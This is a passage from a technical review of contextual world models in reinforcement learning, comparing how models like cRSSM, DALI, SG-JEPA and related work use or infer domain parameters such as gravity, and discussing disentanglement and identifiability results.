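The hidden design scores at least 0.945 inside the training range in every row, which leaves conditioning little to improve. Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?*, offer a reason why this can happen. They define a benchmark's predictive headroom as

I(ξ; x_{t+1} | x_t, a_t)

where x_t is the full state. This is the information that the parameter adds about the next state when the predictor already has the current state and action.

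In one of their simulations, a hidden force pulls a point mass towards one of four corners. Revealing the corner could improve the log-probability of the next state by a measured headroom of only 0.11 nats per step, because the mass has usually been drifting towards that corner already. If its position and velocity gave no clue to the corner, the headroom would be about 1.0 nats. When the team moved the mass to a random position and stopped it every ten steps, the measured headroom rose to 0.47 nats.

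Smirnov and colleagues did not measure CartPole or Walker. The quantity they measured also describes data from a single distribution, so it can explain small gains inside the training range but not failures outside it. Other benchmarks leave much more room for known parameters to help. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Zero-Shot Actuator Inversion* (2026) includes a proof that domain randomisation fails when some environments invert the actuators, so that the same command has opposite effects.

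### Swapping the parameter during imagination

Because ξ is an input to the cRSSM, researchers can replace it with a false value. For example, they can encode observations of a pole of one length and then continue the rollout as if the pole had a different length. Prasanna and colleagues call this dreaming of many worlds, but they report testing only the reconstructed images.

The models first received the true length for poles of 0.1 and 1.0, both outside the training range. The cRSSM drew the short pole slightly blurred but shorter than any in training. For the long pole, it added pixels to the top of the longest one it had seen. The appended design instead drew the shortest and longest poles from training.

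Prasanna and colleagues blame the discrete latent variables in DreamerV3, where s_t consists of 32 variables that each take one of 32 classes. A class can come to represent "long", but training never creates a class for a length beyond the longest example. The cRSSM avoids this limit by passing the length to the decoder as an ordinary number. The supervised RSSM of Fotiadis and colleagues also avoids it because its labelled variables are continuous.

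When given a false length, the cRSSM produced an image that matched that length more closely than the appended design's image did. Prasanna and colleagues take this as a sign that the latent state is disentangled from the parameter, and in their summary for the AutoML website they call this disentanglement the likely source of the better generalisation.

The evidence for that is weak because it consists of a few images with no score, and because the cRSSM's decoder receives ξ directly. The decoder could therefore draw the pole at the false length even if the latent state s_t accurately encoded the true one. The test shows which of these two sources the decoder uses. A regression from s_t to the true length would show whether s_t encodes it.

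A single image also shows nothing about motion. A stronger test would change gravity, which no single frame shows, and compare the pole's imagined fall with its simulated fall at the same gravity.

### DALI: inferring the parameter from recent history

Röder, Benad and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization*, built a version of DreamerV3 that never receives the parameter. Their method, DALI, adds a small transformer that turns the last K observations and actions into a code e_t of eight numbers. It trains this encoder by minimising

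‖o_{t+1} − f(o_t, a_t, e_t)‖²

The predictor f receives only the current observation, the action and the code e_t. Any other information needed to predict the next observation has to come through e_t, which encourages the code to represent gravity. When the observations are images, the code also has to supply velocity, because a single frame doesn't show it, so the loss doesn't separate the parameter from the state. Some versions add a cross-modal loss that makes e_t and s_t linearly predictable from each other.

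DALI can feed the code to the RSSM's encoder alone (shallow integration) or to the dynamics, decoder, actor and critic (deep integration). The appended design and the cRSSM put the true value in these same places.

Röder and colleagues trained ten seeds per method on Walker and on Ball-in-Cup, where the agent swings a ball on a string into a cup. String lengths ran from 0.15 to 0.45 in training, with tests down to 0.03 and up to 0.6. Gravity and actuator strength had the same training ranges as in the cRSSM study. They also tested a four-legged robot, Quadruped. The table gives scores outside the training range. (The hidden scores for the first three rows follow from the percentage gains in the paper.)

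| Task and observations | Hidden | Appended | cRSSM | DALI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-in-Cup, features | 0.198 | 0.227 | 0.278 | 0.372 |
| Ball-in-Cup, pixels | 0.139 | 0.187 | 0.242 | 0.273 |
| Walker, features | 0.751 | 0.702 | 0.749 | 0.781 |
| Quadruped, features | 0.220 | 0.317 | 0.258 | 0.389 |

In all four rows, DALI scores higher than both versions that receive the true parameter value. It scores lower than the appended design on Walker with pixels, 0.758 to 0.777. When one parameter is inside its range and the other is outside, the cRSSM scores higher on Ball-in-Cup with pixels, 0.625 to 0.603.

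The DALI scores come from different variants. The Ball-in-Cup variant uses the cross-modal loss, the Walker variant omits it, and the Quadruped variant uses deep integration. Choosing the best variant for each task somewhat inflates DALI's results, though on Walker with features both shallow variants beat the versions given the true value.

On Ball-in-Cup, DALI feeds its inferred code to the agent in the same place where the appended design puts the true value, ξ. Replacing the true value with the inferred code raised the score with features from 0.227 to 0.372, so the score with the true value is not an upper bound on what an encoder can achieve. Röder and colleagues suggest that models given the true value overfit to the training values, which would also be consistent with the damping result of Luo and colleagues.

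One possible mechanism is that the network has never received a gravity of 19.6, while the inferred code for such an environment may still resemble codes from training. Clipping ξ to the training range at test time would check this without retraining. If the appended design then scored higher, the unfamiliar number would be the problem.

The paper's theory doesn't establish why DALI extrapolates better, because it assumes parameters from the training distribution. The main theorem states that DALI's recurrent memory holds at most slightly less information about ξ than DreamerV3's, although the text presents this as holding more. One supporting proof also has a gap, because it starts from the fact that h_t cannot contain more information about ξ than the code it receives and concludes that h_t contains at least as much.

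Röder and colleagues also ran a counterfactual test, and theirs involved motion. They shifted each of the eight numbers in the code by one standard deviation, generated 2,500 pairs of original and altered rollouts, and trained a classifier to tell them apart. They then examined the number whose change the classifier detected most easily. Raising it on Ball-in-Cup, with no actions, made the ball swing faster on what looked like a shorter string.

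These changes are physically plausible, but a single number altered gravity and string length together. As with the pendulum, the frequency depends on their ratio, so a prediction loss provides little incentive to separate them. Labels for gravity and length could provide that incentive. The comparison is also visual, so it doesn't show whether the frequency changed by the right amount.

### The same rules in a different room

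A constant can make a model's predictions less accurate even when it has no effect on the dynamics. In *Before We Adapt*, Mesbah and Wu (2026) trained two model-based agents, Dyna-Q and TD-MPC, in one room of a grid world called FourRooms, without giving the models any domain parameters. The agent can turn, or move forward one cell unless something blocks it, and these rules are the same in every room. They then measured one-step prediction error in the other rooms without further training, using six seeds for each combination of agent and observation type.

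One type of observation contained the agent's global coordinates and direction. Another replaced the coordinates with the distances to the nearest obstacle in front, behind, left and right, and a third included both coordinates and distances. With coordinates alone, error rose in unfamiliar rooms, especially far from the training range. It stayed much more stable with distances alone, and the combined version was in between.

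The rooms differ in layout as well as location, so Mesbah and Wu also moved the training room, unchanged, by 26 or 39 cells. The shift worsened predictions from coordinates much more than predictions from distances. Linear probes trained on TD-MPC's latent space in the original room to recover the agent's direction or local position sometimes failed elsewhere. The largest failures after a move occurred in models trained on coordinates.

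Part of this result follows from the design, since moving a room leaves its internal distances unchanged. The agents also trained in a single room, so they saw no examples of a change in location. Still, the study shows a risk for supervised disentanglement. A latent variable may match its parameter perfectly, but the predictor will still receive unfamiliar inputs if the state variables also shift with that parameter. The gap between pixels and features in CartPole is consistent with this.

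### Values known only during training

The cRSSM cannot run without ξ, so someone has to measure the parameter wherever the agent works. This is realistic for the mass of a load that a robot can weigh, but less so for the friction of a floor. A supervised latent needs the value only during training, but its encoder then has to infer values that were absent from training. The cRSSM receives the exact value, yet its score on Walker with features still falls from 0.998 to 0.674 when actuator strength leaves the training range, so even a perfect encoder might not prevent such a drop.

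The cRSSM study supplies the labels in both phases, and DALI uses them in neither. Pinon, Orsini and colleagues (2026), in *LeMémoire*, use them in training alone. Their world model stores the transitions it has experienced in the current environment, including those from earlier episodes, and infers a code ê from them. Where the simulator exposes ξ, a small network also turns it into a teacher code t(ξ). The predictor trains with both codes, and an extra loss,

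‖ê − t(ξ)‖²

draws the inferred code towards the teacher's. At test time the model uses only ê.

This differs from the supervision in Fotiadis and colleagues' models because the target is a learned function of the parameters, so no latent variable has to equal gravity or friction. On PushT, a task in which the agent pushes an object to a goal, the model succeeded 72% of the time outside the training range, compared with 50% for the same model trained without the memory. Pinon and colleagues also trained the PushT model without the teacher, and it kept more than two thirds of its gain, so most of the improvement came from the stored experience rather than the labels.

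## A gravity-conditioned model tested far outside its training range

Liu and colleagues published Semigroup-JEPA (SG-JEPA) in September 2026. Like the contextual RSSM, it receives its domain parameter as an input, but they tested it much further from its training data. In the two-dimensional tasks, training gravity follows a normal distribution with a mean of 4 m/s² and a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s². Test gravity ranges from −2 to 10 m/s², twelve standard deviations either side of the mean. Objects fall upwards at −2, float at 0 and bounce rapidly at 10.

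### Predicting latents instead of pixels

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) forecasts the latent variables of the next frame and never has to produce the frame itself. The RSSM needs a decoder during training because its loss compares forecasts with real images. A JEPA's loss compares the predicted code with the encoder's code for the real next frame:

‖ẑ_{t+1} − E(o_{t+1})‖²

The encoder can therefore drop visual details that are hard to predict and irrelevant to the motion.

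By itself, this loss allows a useless solution called collapse, in which the encoder gives every frame the same code and the prediction is always perfect. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), which SG-JEPA extends, prevents collapse with a second loss term called SIGReg. This term projects a batch of codes onto many random directions and penalises each projection for departing from a standard normal distribution. Identical codes have no spread in any direction, so they incur a large penalty. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) avoids collapse by training only the predictor. Its encoder is DINOv2, an image network already trained on a huge collection of pictures.

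In the pendulum experiment of *Frozen in a Frame* (2026), a linear estimate of velocity from a single frame's code had a correlation of −0.01 with the true velocity. A predictor therefore needs several frames. SG-JEPA's predictor receives the latest 20, at 16 frames per second.

Gravity enters as one more coordinate of the action:

ã_t = [u_t; g]

Here u_t is the control signal, such as a robot arm's movement. Liu and colleagues subtract the training mean from g and divide by the training standard deviation before passing the result to the network. In the two-dimensional tasks, about 95% of training inputs lie between −2 and 2 on this scale, while test inputs reach −12 and 12.

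### Training on the model's own predictions

LeWorldModel and DINO-WM train by teacher forcing, in which the predictor always receives the codes of real frames and forecasts one step ahead. In a rollout it has to work from its own forecasts, which it never did in training. SG-JEPA practises the rollout. It starts with 20 real frames, predicts five steps, feeds each prediction back into the history, and minimises

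L_roll = Σ_{k=1}^{5} w_k ‖ẑ_{t+k} − z_{t+k}‖²

plus the SIGReg term. The weights w_k add up to 1 and shrink by 5% per step, so the fifth prediction counts about 81% as much as the first. Gradients from all five errors adjust both the predictor and the encoder.

A small error in gravity matters more as a model predicts more steps ahead. Suppose a model predicts free fall as if gravity were 0.1 m/s² too strong. After one frame, or 1/16 of a second, the predicted position is off by ½ × 0.1 × (1/16)² ≈ 0.0002 metres, which hardly affects a one-step loss. The error grows with the square of time, so it is 25 times larger after five frames and about 1,900 times larger after 44, when it reaches roughly 0.38 metres.

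SG-JEPA is named after the semigroup formed by its repeated updates. With gravity fixed and no control, applying the update k times and then l times is the same as applying it k + l times. Any model that reuses one predictor has this property, including both baselines. SG-JEPA differs in its training, which penalises errors in the first five repetitions.

### Errors after 44 steps

In the two-dimensional tasks, a square or a right triangle receives one push inside a box, then falls and collides with the walls. Training uses 8,000 simulated episodes per shape. In Approach Ball, a ball flies through three-dimensional space. Gravity in its training data has a mean of 9.8 and a standard deviation of 2, and the tests use gravity from 0 to 20, about five standard deviations on either side of the mean.

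To measure errors in physical units, Liu and colleagues trained a small network, or probe, to read position and velocity from the codes of real frames, then applied it to predicted codes. They tested two predictors: a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which resembles an LSTM, and a selective state-space model (SSM), a newer recurrent design. The table gives the average error over all test gravities after 44 steps, or 2.75 seconds.

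| Task | Measure | LeWorldModel | DINO-WM | SG-JEPA (GRU) | SG-JEPA (SSM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | Position (m) | 2.074 | 2.006 | 1.034 | 1.148 |
| | Velocity (m/s) | 2.631 | 3.082 | 1.915 | 2.007 |
| | Rotation (turns) | 0.321 | 0.341 | 0.236 | 0.249 |
| Triangle | Position (m) | 2.625 | 2.764 | 2.529 | 2.665 |
| | Velocity (m/s) | 3.121 | 3.574 | 3.001 | 2.765 |
| | Rotation (turns) | 0.946 | 0.875 | 0.904 | 0.911 |
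| Ball | Position (m) | 0.123 | 0.115 | 0.076 | 0.079 |
| | Velocity (m/s) | 1.140 | 0.741 | 0.783 | 0.886 |

On squares, the GRU version has about half the position error of either baseline. On triangles, its position error is only 9% lower than DINO-WM's, and DINO-WM predicts rotation better. DINO-WM also predicts position better early in the forecast, with an error of 0.53 metres after five steps against 0.97 for SG-JEPA. Liu and colleagues suggest that the triangle's asymmetric collisions amplify small errors. LeWorldModel's position error on squares barely grows after step 16, from 1.93 to 2.07 metres, which suggests that its forecast no longer follows the square by then. All four models have larger errors than that on triangles, so the late comparison there may not mean much.

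For the ball, SG-JEPA reduces DINO-WM's final position error by 34%, but its final velocity error is 6% higher. (The paper's main text gives 34% as the reduction in average position error over the rollout. By the appendix's figures that reduction is 30%.)

Liu and colleagues conclude that the gains are largest far from the training gravity, but several of their results don't fit this. SG-JEPA predicts the ball's velocity best at central and moderate gravities, but DINO-WM does best at the highest ones and LeWorldModel at the lowest few. SG-JEPA has the lowest position error at 22 of the 25 gravities, but LeWorldModel has the lowest at the weakest ones. On squares, SG-JEPA leads across most of the range, and the few exceptions are mainly in velocity at the highest gravities. Each model was trained only once, so small differences could be due to chance.

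### Robot control by gravity

For the control tasks, Liu and colleagues froze each encoder and trained a separate diffusion policy on its codes. The policy is a network that turns random noise into a block of actions, based on the last 20 frames and the value of gravity. It does not use the world model's predictor, so these tests measure how useful the encoder's codes are, not how accurate the forecasts are.

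| Task | Training gravity (mean, standard deviation) | DINO-WM success | SG-JEPA (GRU) success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch a bouncing ball | 4, 0.5 | 9.5% | 23.3% |
| Keep a ball bouncing on a paddle | 9.8, 2 | 17.7% | 23.8% |
| Hit a ball into a basket | 9.8, 2 | 27.4% | 30.5% |

In the catching task, SG-JEPA has a clear lead from gravity 0 to 9. The encoder helps most near the training mean, where success rises from 16.0% to 42.3%, a gain of 26 percentage points compared with 14 on average. Success also peaks at zero gravity, probably because the ball doesn't bounce and its path is easy to predict. Both policies do poorly at negative and very high gravities.

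In the paddle task, neither policy completes a bounce at zero gravity, because a ball moving upwards never comes back down.

On the basket task, DINO-WM succeeds 61.2% of the time at a gravity of 13.9, and SG-JEPA 1.8%. At 16.0, SG-JEPA succeeds 58.6% of the time and DINO-WM 0.8%. Both results held in five repeated tests of the same trained policies. If the 25 test gravities count equally, each of these two gravities shifts the overall difference by more than 2 percentage points, so the overall lead of 3 points is weak evidence of which encoder is better. DINO-WM's policy hits the ball slightly more often, although fewer of its hits go in.

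### The baselines receive gravity too

Liu and colleagues present gravity conditioning as one of SG-JEPA's additions to LeWorldModel, but their appendix indicates that the baselines receive gravity too. The action record of every dataset contains the gravity value g, the LeWorldModel baseline keeps the same action preprocessing, and DINO-WM receives actions in the same way. For the flying ball, g is the whole action. Access to gravity therefore can't explain SG-JEPA's lead, and LeWorldModel's errors show that a model can receive the correct value of g and still predict badly.

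SG-JEPA's predictors respond to the gravity value they are given. In one test on squares, Liu and colleagues kept the real motion fixed and gave the model false gravities. When the true gravity was 2, 4 or 6 m/s², the error was lowest with the true value, for both a GRU and a transformer (a network that can draw directly on any frame in its history). Gravities of 2 and 6 are four standard deviations from the training mean, so the result is evidence that the learned response to gravity extends beyond the training range. However, the false values differed from the true one by at least 2 m/s², so a predictor that responds only roughly to gravity could still pass.

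It is harder to tell how much of SG-JEPA's lead over LeWorldModel comes from the five-step loss, because the models also differ in their predictors (LeWorldModel uses a transformer) and in the weight on SIGReg. On squares, that weight is 0.72 for SG-JEPA and 0.09 for LeWorldModel. Liu and colleagues found that in models trained with the five-step loss, weights from 0.09 to 0.36 produced blurred squares and visible position errors. LeWorldModel may therefore do badly on squares partly because of its low weight. In the basket task, where both models use 0.09, their success rates are close, at 30.4% for SG-JEPA and 28.8% for LeWorldModel. The paper compares training rollouts of 5, 10 and 20 steps but doesn't include a GRU model trained on one step, which would isolate the effect of the loss.

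Other studies give mixed evidence on rollout training:

- Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, found that training on longer horizons made position and velocity easier to estimate from the latents.
- Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*, kept the visual encoder frozen and tried losses of up to six steps. Two steps worked best for simulated navigation and six for manipulation with real robots.
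- In *Progress-JEPA* (2026), three training runs with an added rollout loss achieved 78%, 86% and 7% success on PushT.

### Encoder or predictor

The paper's abstract attributes most of SG-JEPA's advantage to better features in the encoder, but its introduction attributes the advantage to the GRU predictor. The introduction bases this on an experiment that replaced either the encoder or the predictor of a trained model with a new one, then retrained both parts together. Replacing the encoder reportedly left performance unchanged, while replacing the predictor made it worse. The paper gives no figures for this experiment.

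Liu and colleagues do give figures for another swap on squares. They trained one encoder jointly with a GRU predictor and another with a transformer, both using the five-step loss. They then froze the encoders and trained new predictors to replace the originals. The overall error in the table averages all 44 steps and excludes the probe's error on real frames. The position and velocity errors are for step 44.

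| Encoder trained with | New predictor | Overall error | Position | Velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | GRU | 1.376 | 3.004 | 3.803 |
| GRU | Transformer | 1.269 | 3.036 | 3.769 |
| Transformer | GRU | 1.555 | 2.828 | 5.343 |
| Transformer | Transformer | 1.453 | 2.854 | 4.849 |

With either new predictor, the GRU-trained encoder gives about 12% lower overall error than the other encoder. The improvement is mainly in velocity, and position error is slightly higher. A new transformer predicts better than a new GRU with either encoder, so the GRU isn't inherently the better forecaster. These results support the abstract's claim that training with a GRU produces a better encoder.

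But the original encoder–predictor pairs were far more accurate than any combination in the table. By the same measure, on the same test episodes, the overall error was 0.380 for the original GRU pair and 0.458 for the transformer pair. Replacing the original GRU with a new one made the error 3.6 times as large, even with the same encoder. The encoder's 12% effect is much smaller. The paper doesn't explain why, but it agrees with the introduction's point that much of the accuracy is lost when the original predictor is replaced.

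The abstract's explanation is that sending the rollout loss into the encoder trains it to keep features that the predictor can carry forward. The swap can't test this either, because both encoders received that loss. A direct test would train two otherwise identical models, but stop the gradients from steps two to five before they reach the encoder in one of them.

### One-step error and its growth

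The appendix contains a simplified linear model of how forecast errors arise. Let φ_t be a complete list of features of the scene, and suppose they change according to φ_{t+1} = T(g)φ_t, where T(g) is a matrix that depends on gravity. The encoder keeps only some combinations of these features, z_t = Wφ_t, and the predictor applies its own matrix, ẑ_{t+1} = Â(g)z_t. Leaving out random noise, the error of one step from a correct code is

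δ_t = [A(g) − Â(g)] z_t + C(g) φ_t

The matrix A(g) is the part of the true update that uses only the retained features, so the first term is the predictor's error. C(g) is the effect that discarded features have on the next code. For example, if the encoder keeps position but discards velocity, the next position still depends on velocity, which no predictor can recover from the current position alone.

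In a rollout, each of these errors passes through all the remaining updates. After h steps the total is

e_h = Σ_{j=0}^{h−1} Â(g)^{h−1−j} δ_j

Depending on Â(g), the individual errors can grow, shrink or cancel.

Liu and colleagues looked for both effects by fitting new GRU predictors to the frozen encoders of SG-JEPA and DINO-WM. In one-step predictions from real frames without collisions, SG-JEPA's encoder gave a lower error at all 25 gravities, and about 32% lower at gravities of 2 or less and 6 or more. In free rollouts, the gap between the encoders was several times larger, peaking at about 0.38 around step 20 before narrowing. The one-step gap stayed below 0.06. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rollout loss, because SG-JEPA's encoder was trained on videos of squares and DINO-WM's was not.

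The linear model also shows how a loss over more prediction steps can change which features are worth keeping. Suppose an encoder must merge two decaying quantities into one number, and the predictor must apply a single decay factor to it. One encoder merges quantities that keep 40% and 80% of their value per step, and another merges quantities that keep 15% and 60%. The first has the lower squared error after one step (0.040 against 0.051), but with the same decay factors, the second has the lower error after two steps (0.031 against 0.059). A one-step loss would therefore select the first encoder, and a two-step loss could select the second. This example proves that the preference can reverse, but not that it did in SG-JEPA.

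For unseen gravities, Liu and colleagues prove a bound on the one-step error. If the true update and the predictor's update both depend on gravity through a straight line, the bound is proportional to

√(1 + (g − μ)²/σ²)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of training gravity. At g = 10 in the square task this factor is about 12, so the bound allows a one-step error 12 times as large as at the training mean. For the ball at g = 20 it is about 5. Straight-line dependence holds for free fall, but a neural network need not follow it, and collisions break it even in the true motion. As gravity increases, the height of a falling object at a given moment decreases steadily until the object reaches the floor, and then stops changing.

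Without such an assumption there is no bound at all. Suppose a model has trained at gravities of 3, 4 and 5. Adding a multiple of

q(g) = (g − 3)(g − 4)(g − 5)/210

to its update changes nothing at those three values, because q is zero there. At g = 10, q equals 1, so the change can be as large as one likes. Two smooth models can thus agree at every training gravity and differ arbitrarily at a new one. The drop in accuracy that Luo and colleagues found with unfamiliar damping is consistent with this.

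Training on a wider range of gravities is a more dependable remedy. Liu and colleagues trained SG-JEPA further on 800 episodes at each of four gravities (0, 2, 6 and 8), mixed with episodes from the original distribution. At 13 gravities in between, average error fell by 14% on squares and 21% on triangles. Seven of those 13 were within three standard deviations of the original mean, so the average may understate the gain at unfamiliar values.

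Lower one-step error doesn't always make a model more useful. In *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, Cheung and He (2026) continued training LeWorldModel on PushT. The first extra epoch cut one-step error by 32% and raised planning success from 90.0% to 94.4%. Four more epochs cut the error by a further 11%, but success hardly changed. Training the encoder to predict the true physical state reduced one-step error by 42%, but the same amount of extra training without those labels reduced it by 40%, so nearly all of the reduction came from the extra training.

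### Models that generate pixels

SG-JEPA's results, like others from parameter conditioning, concern only how the predictor uses a parameter, which doesn't depend much on whether the model outputs latents or images. The supervised RSSM also trains one step ahead and then rolls forward in latent space, so its errors can grow in the same way. A multi-step latent loss could therefore be added to it, and Hafner and colleagues had already explored supervising several latent horizons.

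The possible benefit to the encoder is less certain to transfer. A JEPA's encoder can discard whatever the predictor can't carry forward, but the encoder of a pixel-generating model must keep everything the decoder needs to draw the frame. Pixel losses can also interfere with prediction. DINO-WM performed worse when Zhou and colleagues also trained its predictor on the loss from its optional decoder.

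Changes in gravity are unusually easy for the encoder to handle, because gravity isn't visible in any single frame. A square in mid-air looks the same at a gravity of 4 or 10, although at −2 it may come to rest against the ceiling, a position that would rarely appear in training frames. By contrast, a pixel-generating model tested on a longer pendulum also has to encode and draw an unfamiliar length.

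## Recovering parameters without labels, and parameters that cannot be recovered

DALI inferred a useful code without receiving any parameter values, but one number in that code affected both gravity and string length. Earlier work on images showed why such mixing is hard to avoid without labels.

### A rotation that the data cannot detect

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that observations alone, however many there are, cannot guarantee a disentangled code. A method also needs assumptions, called inductive biases, that fit both the model and the data.

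The argument is easiest to follow with two factors, a and b, that are independent and have standard normal distributions. Define

a′ = (a + b)/√2, b′ = (a − b)/√2

Suppose a and b are independent standard normal variables, and a rotation mixes them into a′ and b′. The new variables are also independent and standard normal, because rotation does not change a two-dimensional standard normal distribution. A decoder given a′ and b′ can undo the rotation and produce the same data as a decoder given a and b. The two models therefore assign the same probability to any dataset, even though changing a′ alone changes both a and b. The data alone give no basis for choosing between them.

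The theorem covers any number of independent factors with continuous distributions. The proof converts each factor to a standard normal variable, applies a rotation or reflection whose matrix has no zero entries, and then reverses the conversions. There are infinitely many such matrices. Because of the conversions, the theorem applies to uniformly distributed factors, like the parameters in many simulators, as much as to normal ones.

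Locatello and colleagues tested whether real data might still suit the assumptions built into existing methods. They trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets, using six VAE variants designed to disentangle without labels. The choice of variant explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Variant and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. When the team chose settings by their score on one dataset and applied them to another, the resulting model matched or beat a randomly chosen one only 59% of the time. The longer version of the paper, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that a code can count as disentangled by one score but not by another.

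Under the theorem, an unlabelled code can still contain information about the parameters. Fotiadis and colleagues found this in their plain VAEs, where a regression could recover the parameters from the latent variables but no single variable corresponded to any of them.

Locatello and colleagues also found no reliable sign that disentangled codes reduce the number of examples needed to learn a later task. They warn that their models rarely disentangled well, so supervised models might do better.

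### A hundred labels

The impossibility result no longer applies once a method uses some true factor values. *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels* tested how many are needed, using over 52,000 models on four image datasets. Each method had either 100 or 1,000 labelled images, and 100 labels covered 0.01% to 0.5% of a dataset.

The team compared two ways of using the labels. In the first, they trained models without labels and used the labels only to pick the best model. In the second, they added a label term to the training loss, as the supervised VAE does. With 100 labels, the second method did better in 70.5% of the comparisons. It still did better in 64.8% when the labels were rounded to at most five values, and in 67.5% when each label had a 10% chance of being random. An encoder trained only on the labels, with no reconstruction loss, did worse than models that also learned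 from the unlabelled images.

Fotiadis and colleagues labelled all 8,000 of their training trajectories. If the image results carry over, an engineer could weigh the load, even roughly, in a hundred robot trials and leave the rest unlabelled. But the labels for a world model usually cover its domain parameters and not its state, and the closest condition in the image study, with labels for only two of the factors, was less encouraging. Training on 100 labelled images was no better than using them to pick a model. With 1,000 labelled images, training on them was better in 62.6% of comparisons.

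### Parameters that stay constant

With time series, unlike single images, we can assume that domain parameters stay constant throughout a trajectory. A latent variable constrained to stay constant cannot track the changing state. This constraint separates the parameters from the state but not from each other, because if a and b are constant, so are a + b and a − b.

Yao, Muller and Locatello (2024), in *Marrying Causal Representation Learning with Dynamical Systems for Science*, set out what more is needed. They begin with structural identifiability, which requires that two parameter settings produce the same trajectory only if they are the same setting:

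x_ξ₁(t) = x_ξ₂(t) for all t if and only if ξ₁ = ξ₂

The parameters a and b in dx/dt = abx are not identifiable, because a = 2, b = 3 gives the same growth as a = 1, b = 6. Replacing them with their product c = ab makes the system identifiable.

If the form of the equation is known, the parameters of an identifiable system can be found by search. One simulates the system with a guess ξ̂ and adjusts the guess to minimise

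‖F(ξ̂) − x‖²

where F is the simulator and x the recorded trajectory. Without noise, the true parameters bring this error to zero and no others do. Yao and colleagues call this full identification. (The proof also needs the recording to be frequent enough. A wheel filmed at 20 frames per second looks the same at 1 turn per second as at 21, although the two motions differ between frames.)

If the equation is unknown, their guarantee is weaker and needs pairs of trajectories that share some parameters. An encoder g and a learned solver F̂ minimise

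‖g(x)_S − g(x̃)_S‖² + ‖F̂(g(x)) − x‖² + ‖F̂(g(x̃)) − x̃‖²

where x and x̃ are the paired trajectories and S marks the latent variables reserved for the shared parameters. The first term makes those variables agree across the pair, and the other two make the whole code sufficient to reconstruct both trajectories. At the minimum, the reserved variables contain everything about the shared parameters and nothing about the others. This is partial identification, because several shared parameters may still be mixed together within the block. With neither a known equation nor pairs, Yao and colleagues conclude from the impossibility theorem that the parameters are in general not identifiable.

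Both guarantees assume noiseless, deterministic systems and unlimited data.

### Simulated systems, wind and sea temperature

Yao and colleagues tested full identification on 63 systems with known equations and on a cart-pole, with 100 parameter settings each. The average error was about 0.00006 for a frictionless pendulum and 0.009 for the Lotka–Volterra equations. The supervised VAE inferred some Lotka–Volterra parameters poorly, but it had noisy data and no equation.

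The partial identification experiment used simulations of global winds with an atmospheric layer either 8,000 or 20,000 metres thick. It split a 12-number code into three blocks and reserved one for the conditions that a pair of simulations shared. A simple classifier predicted the thickness almost perfectly from that block and much less accurately from the other two. Two baselines reached about 60% accuracy from every block, little better than guessing between the two thicknesses.

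The third dataset was weekly sea surface temperature from 1990 to 2023. Nobody knows its true parameters, so the team paired nearby locations at the same latitude and checked whether the shared code revealed the climate zone (tropical, temperate or polar). They compared two models trained on these pairs with two baselines. The first model, the mechanistic identifier, decodes its code through a differentiable equation solver. The second, the contrastive identifier, has no decoder and so cannot forecast. The baselines were Ada-GVAE, an older paired-data VAE with an ordinary decoder, and TI-MNN, which has the solver but no paired training.

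| Model | Zone accuracy: familiar longitudes | Held-out longitudes | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada-GVAE | 46.8% | 46.7% | 0.043 |
| TI-MNN | 69.7% | 66.8% | 0.024 |
| Contrastive identifier | 90.4% | 86.1% | – |
| Mechanistic identifier | 90.2% | 82.4% | 0.007 |

Neither of the tests that the paper calls out of distribution involves a new parameter value. The first holds out a strip of 10° of longitude, but the zone depends on latitude, and the strip crosses the same latitudes as the rest of the ocean. The second forecasts the last four years at places seen in training. A comparable pendulum test would film pendulums of the same lengths on another day. The results do show that the code transfers across space and time.

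### Sparse influence on the state

*Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (Baumgartner, Lei and colleagues, 2026) replaces the pairs with the physical assumption that each parameter directly affects only part of the state. Suppose θ₁ affects only x₁, and θ₂ affects only x₂. A model that uses the true parameters needs two connections, while one that uses ½(θ₁ + θ₂) and ½(θ₁ − θ₂) needs four, because it has to combine both numbers to work out either effect. Training can therefore discourage this mixing, which was undetectable in the setting of the impossibility theorem, by penalising the extra connections.

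How far this goes depends on which parameters affect which state variables. Write Ch(i) for the state variables that parameter i affects, and Pa(a) for the parameters that affect state variable a. The theorem guarantees separation if, for every parameter i,

⋂_{a ∈ Ch(i)} Pa(a) = {i}

In words, no other parameter may affect everything that parameter i affects. The Lotka–Volterra equations fail this condition, since the prey's birth rate α and the predation rate β both act on the prey and on nothing else. Sparsity is therefore not guaranteed to separate them, but labels can, because the terms αx and βxy change the prey population in different ways.

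Baumgartner and colleagues weaken the condition by letting the connections depend on the state. When balls bounce around a box, any ball's mass can eventually affect any other ball, so everything is connected over a whole trajectory. At a given moment, though, mass affects only the balls that are colliding. A parameter is separable if no other parameter shares all of its effects in every such situation.

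The theorem also requires the learned model to reproduce the true trajectories using no more connections than the true system has. The system must be able to move between all regions of its state space, or a model could use a different code in each region. Each connection must also have a distinct effect. Even then, the theorem does not determine the order or units of the latent variables, so a variable might encode a length, its logarithm or its negative.

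The model is a VAE that encodes a trajectory into parameters, then reconstructs it from those parameters and the initial state. The decoder, SPARTAN, is a transformer that samples a yes-or-no mask for each connection at each step. Training minimises the number of open paths through these masks while keeping the other losses below a set limit. The model first learns to reconstruct trajectories and then starts closing connections.

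The team tested four simulated systems with eight random seeds each. For each true parameter, they found the largest share of its variance explained by any single latent variable, then averaged these shares to get a score. SPARTAN consistently scored close to 1 on all four systems. A decoder limited to one fixed set of connections scored close to 1 only on the two systems that meet the stricter condition. An ordinary transformer also did well on the bouncing balls, perhaps because its attention already tends to concentrate on a few connections.

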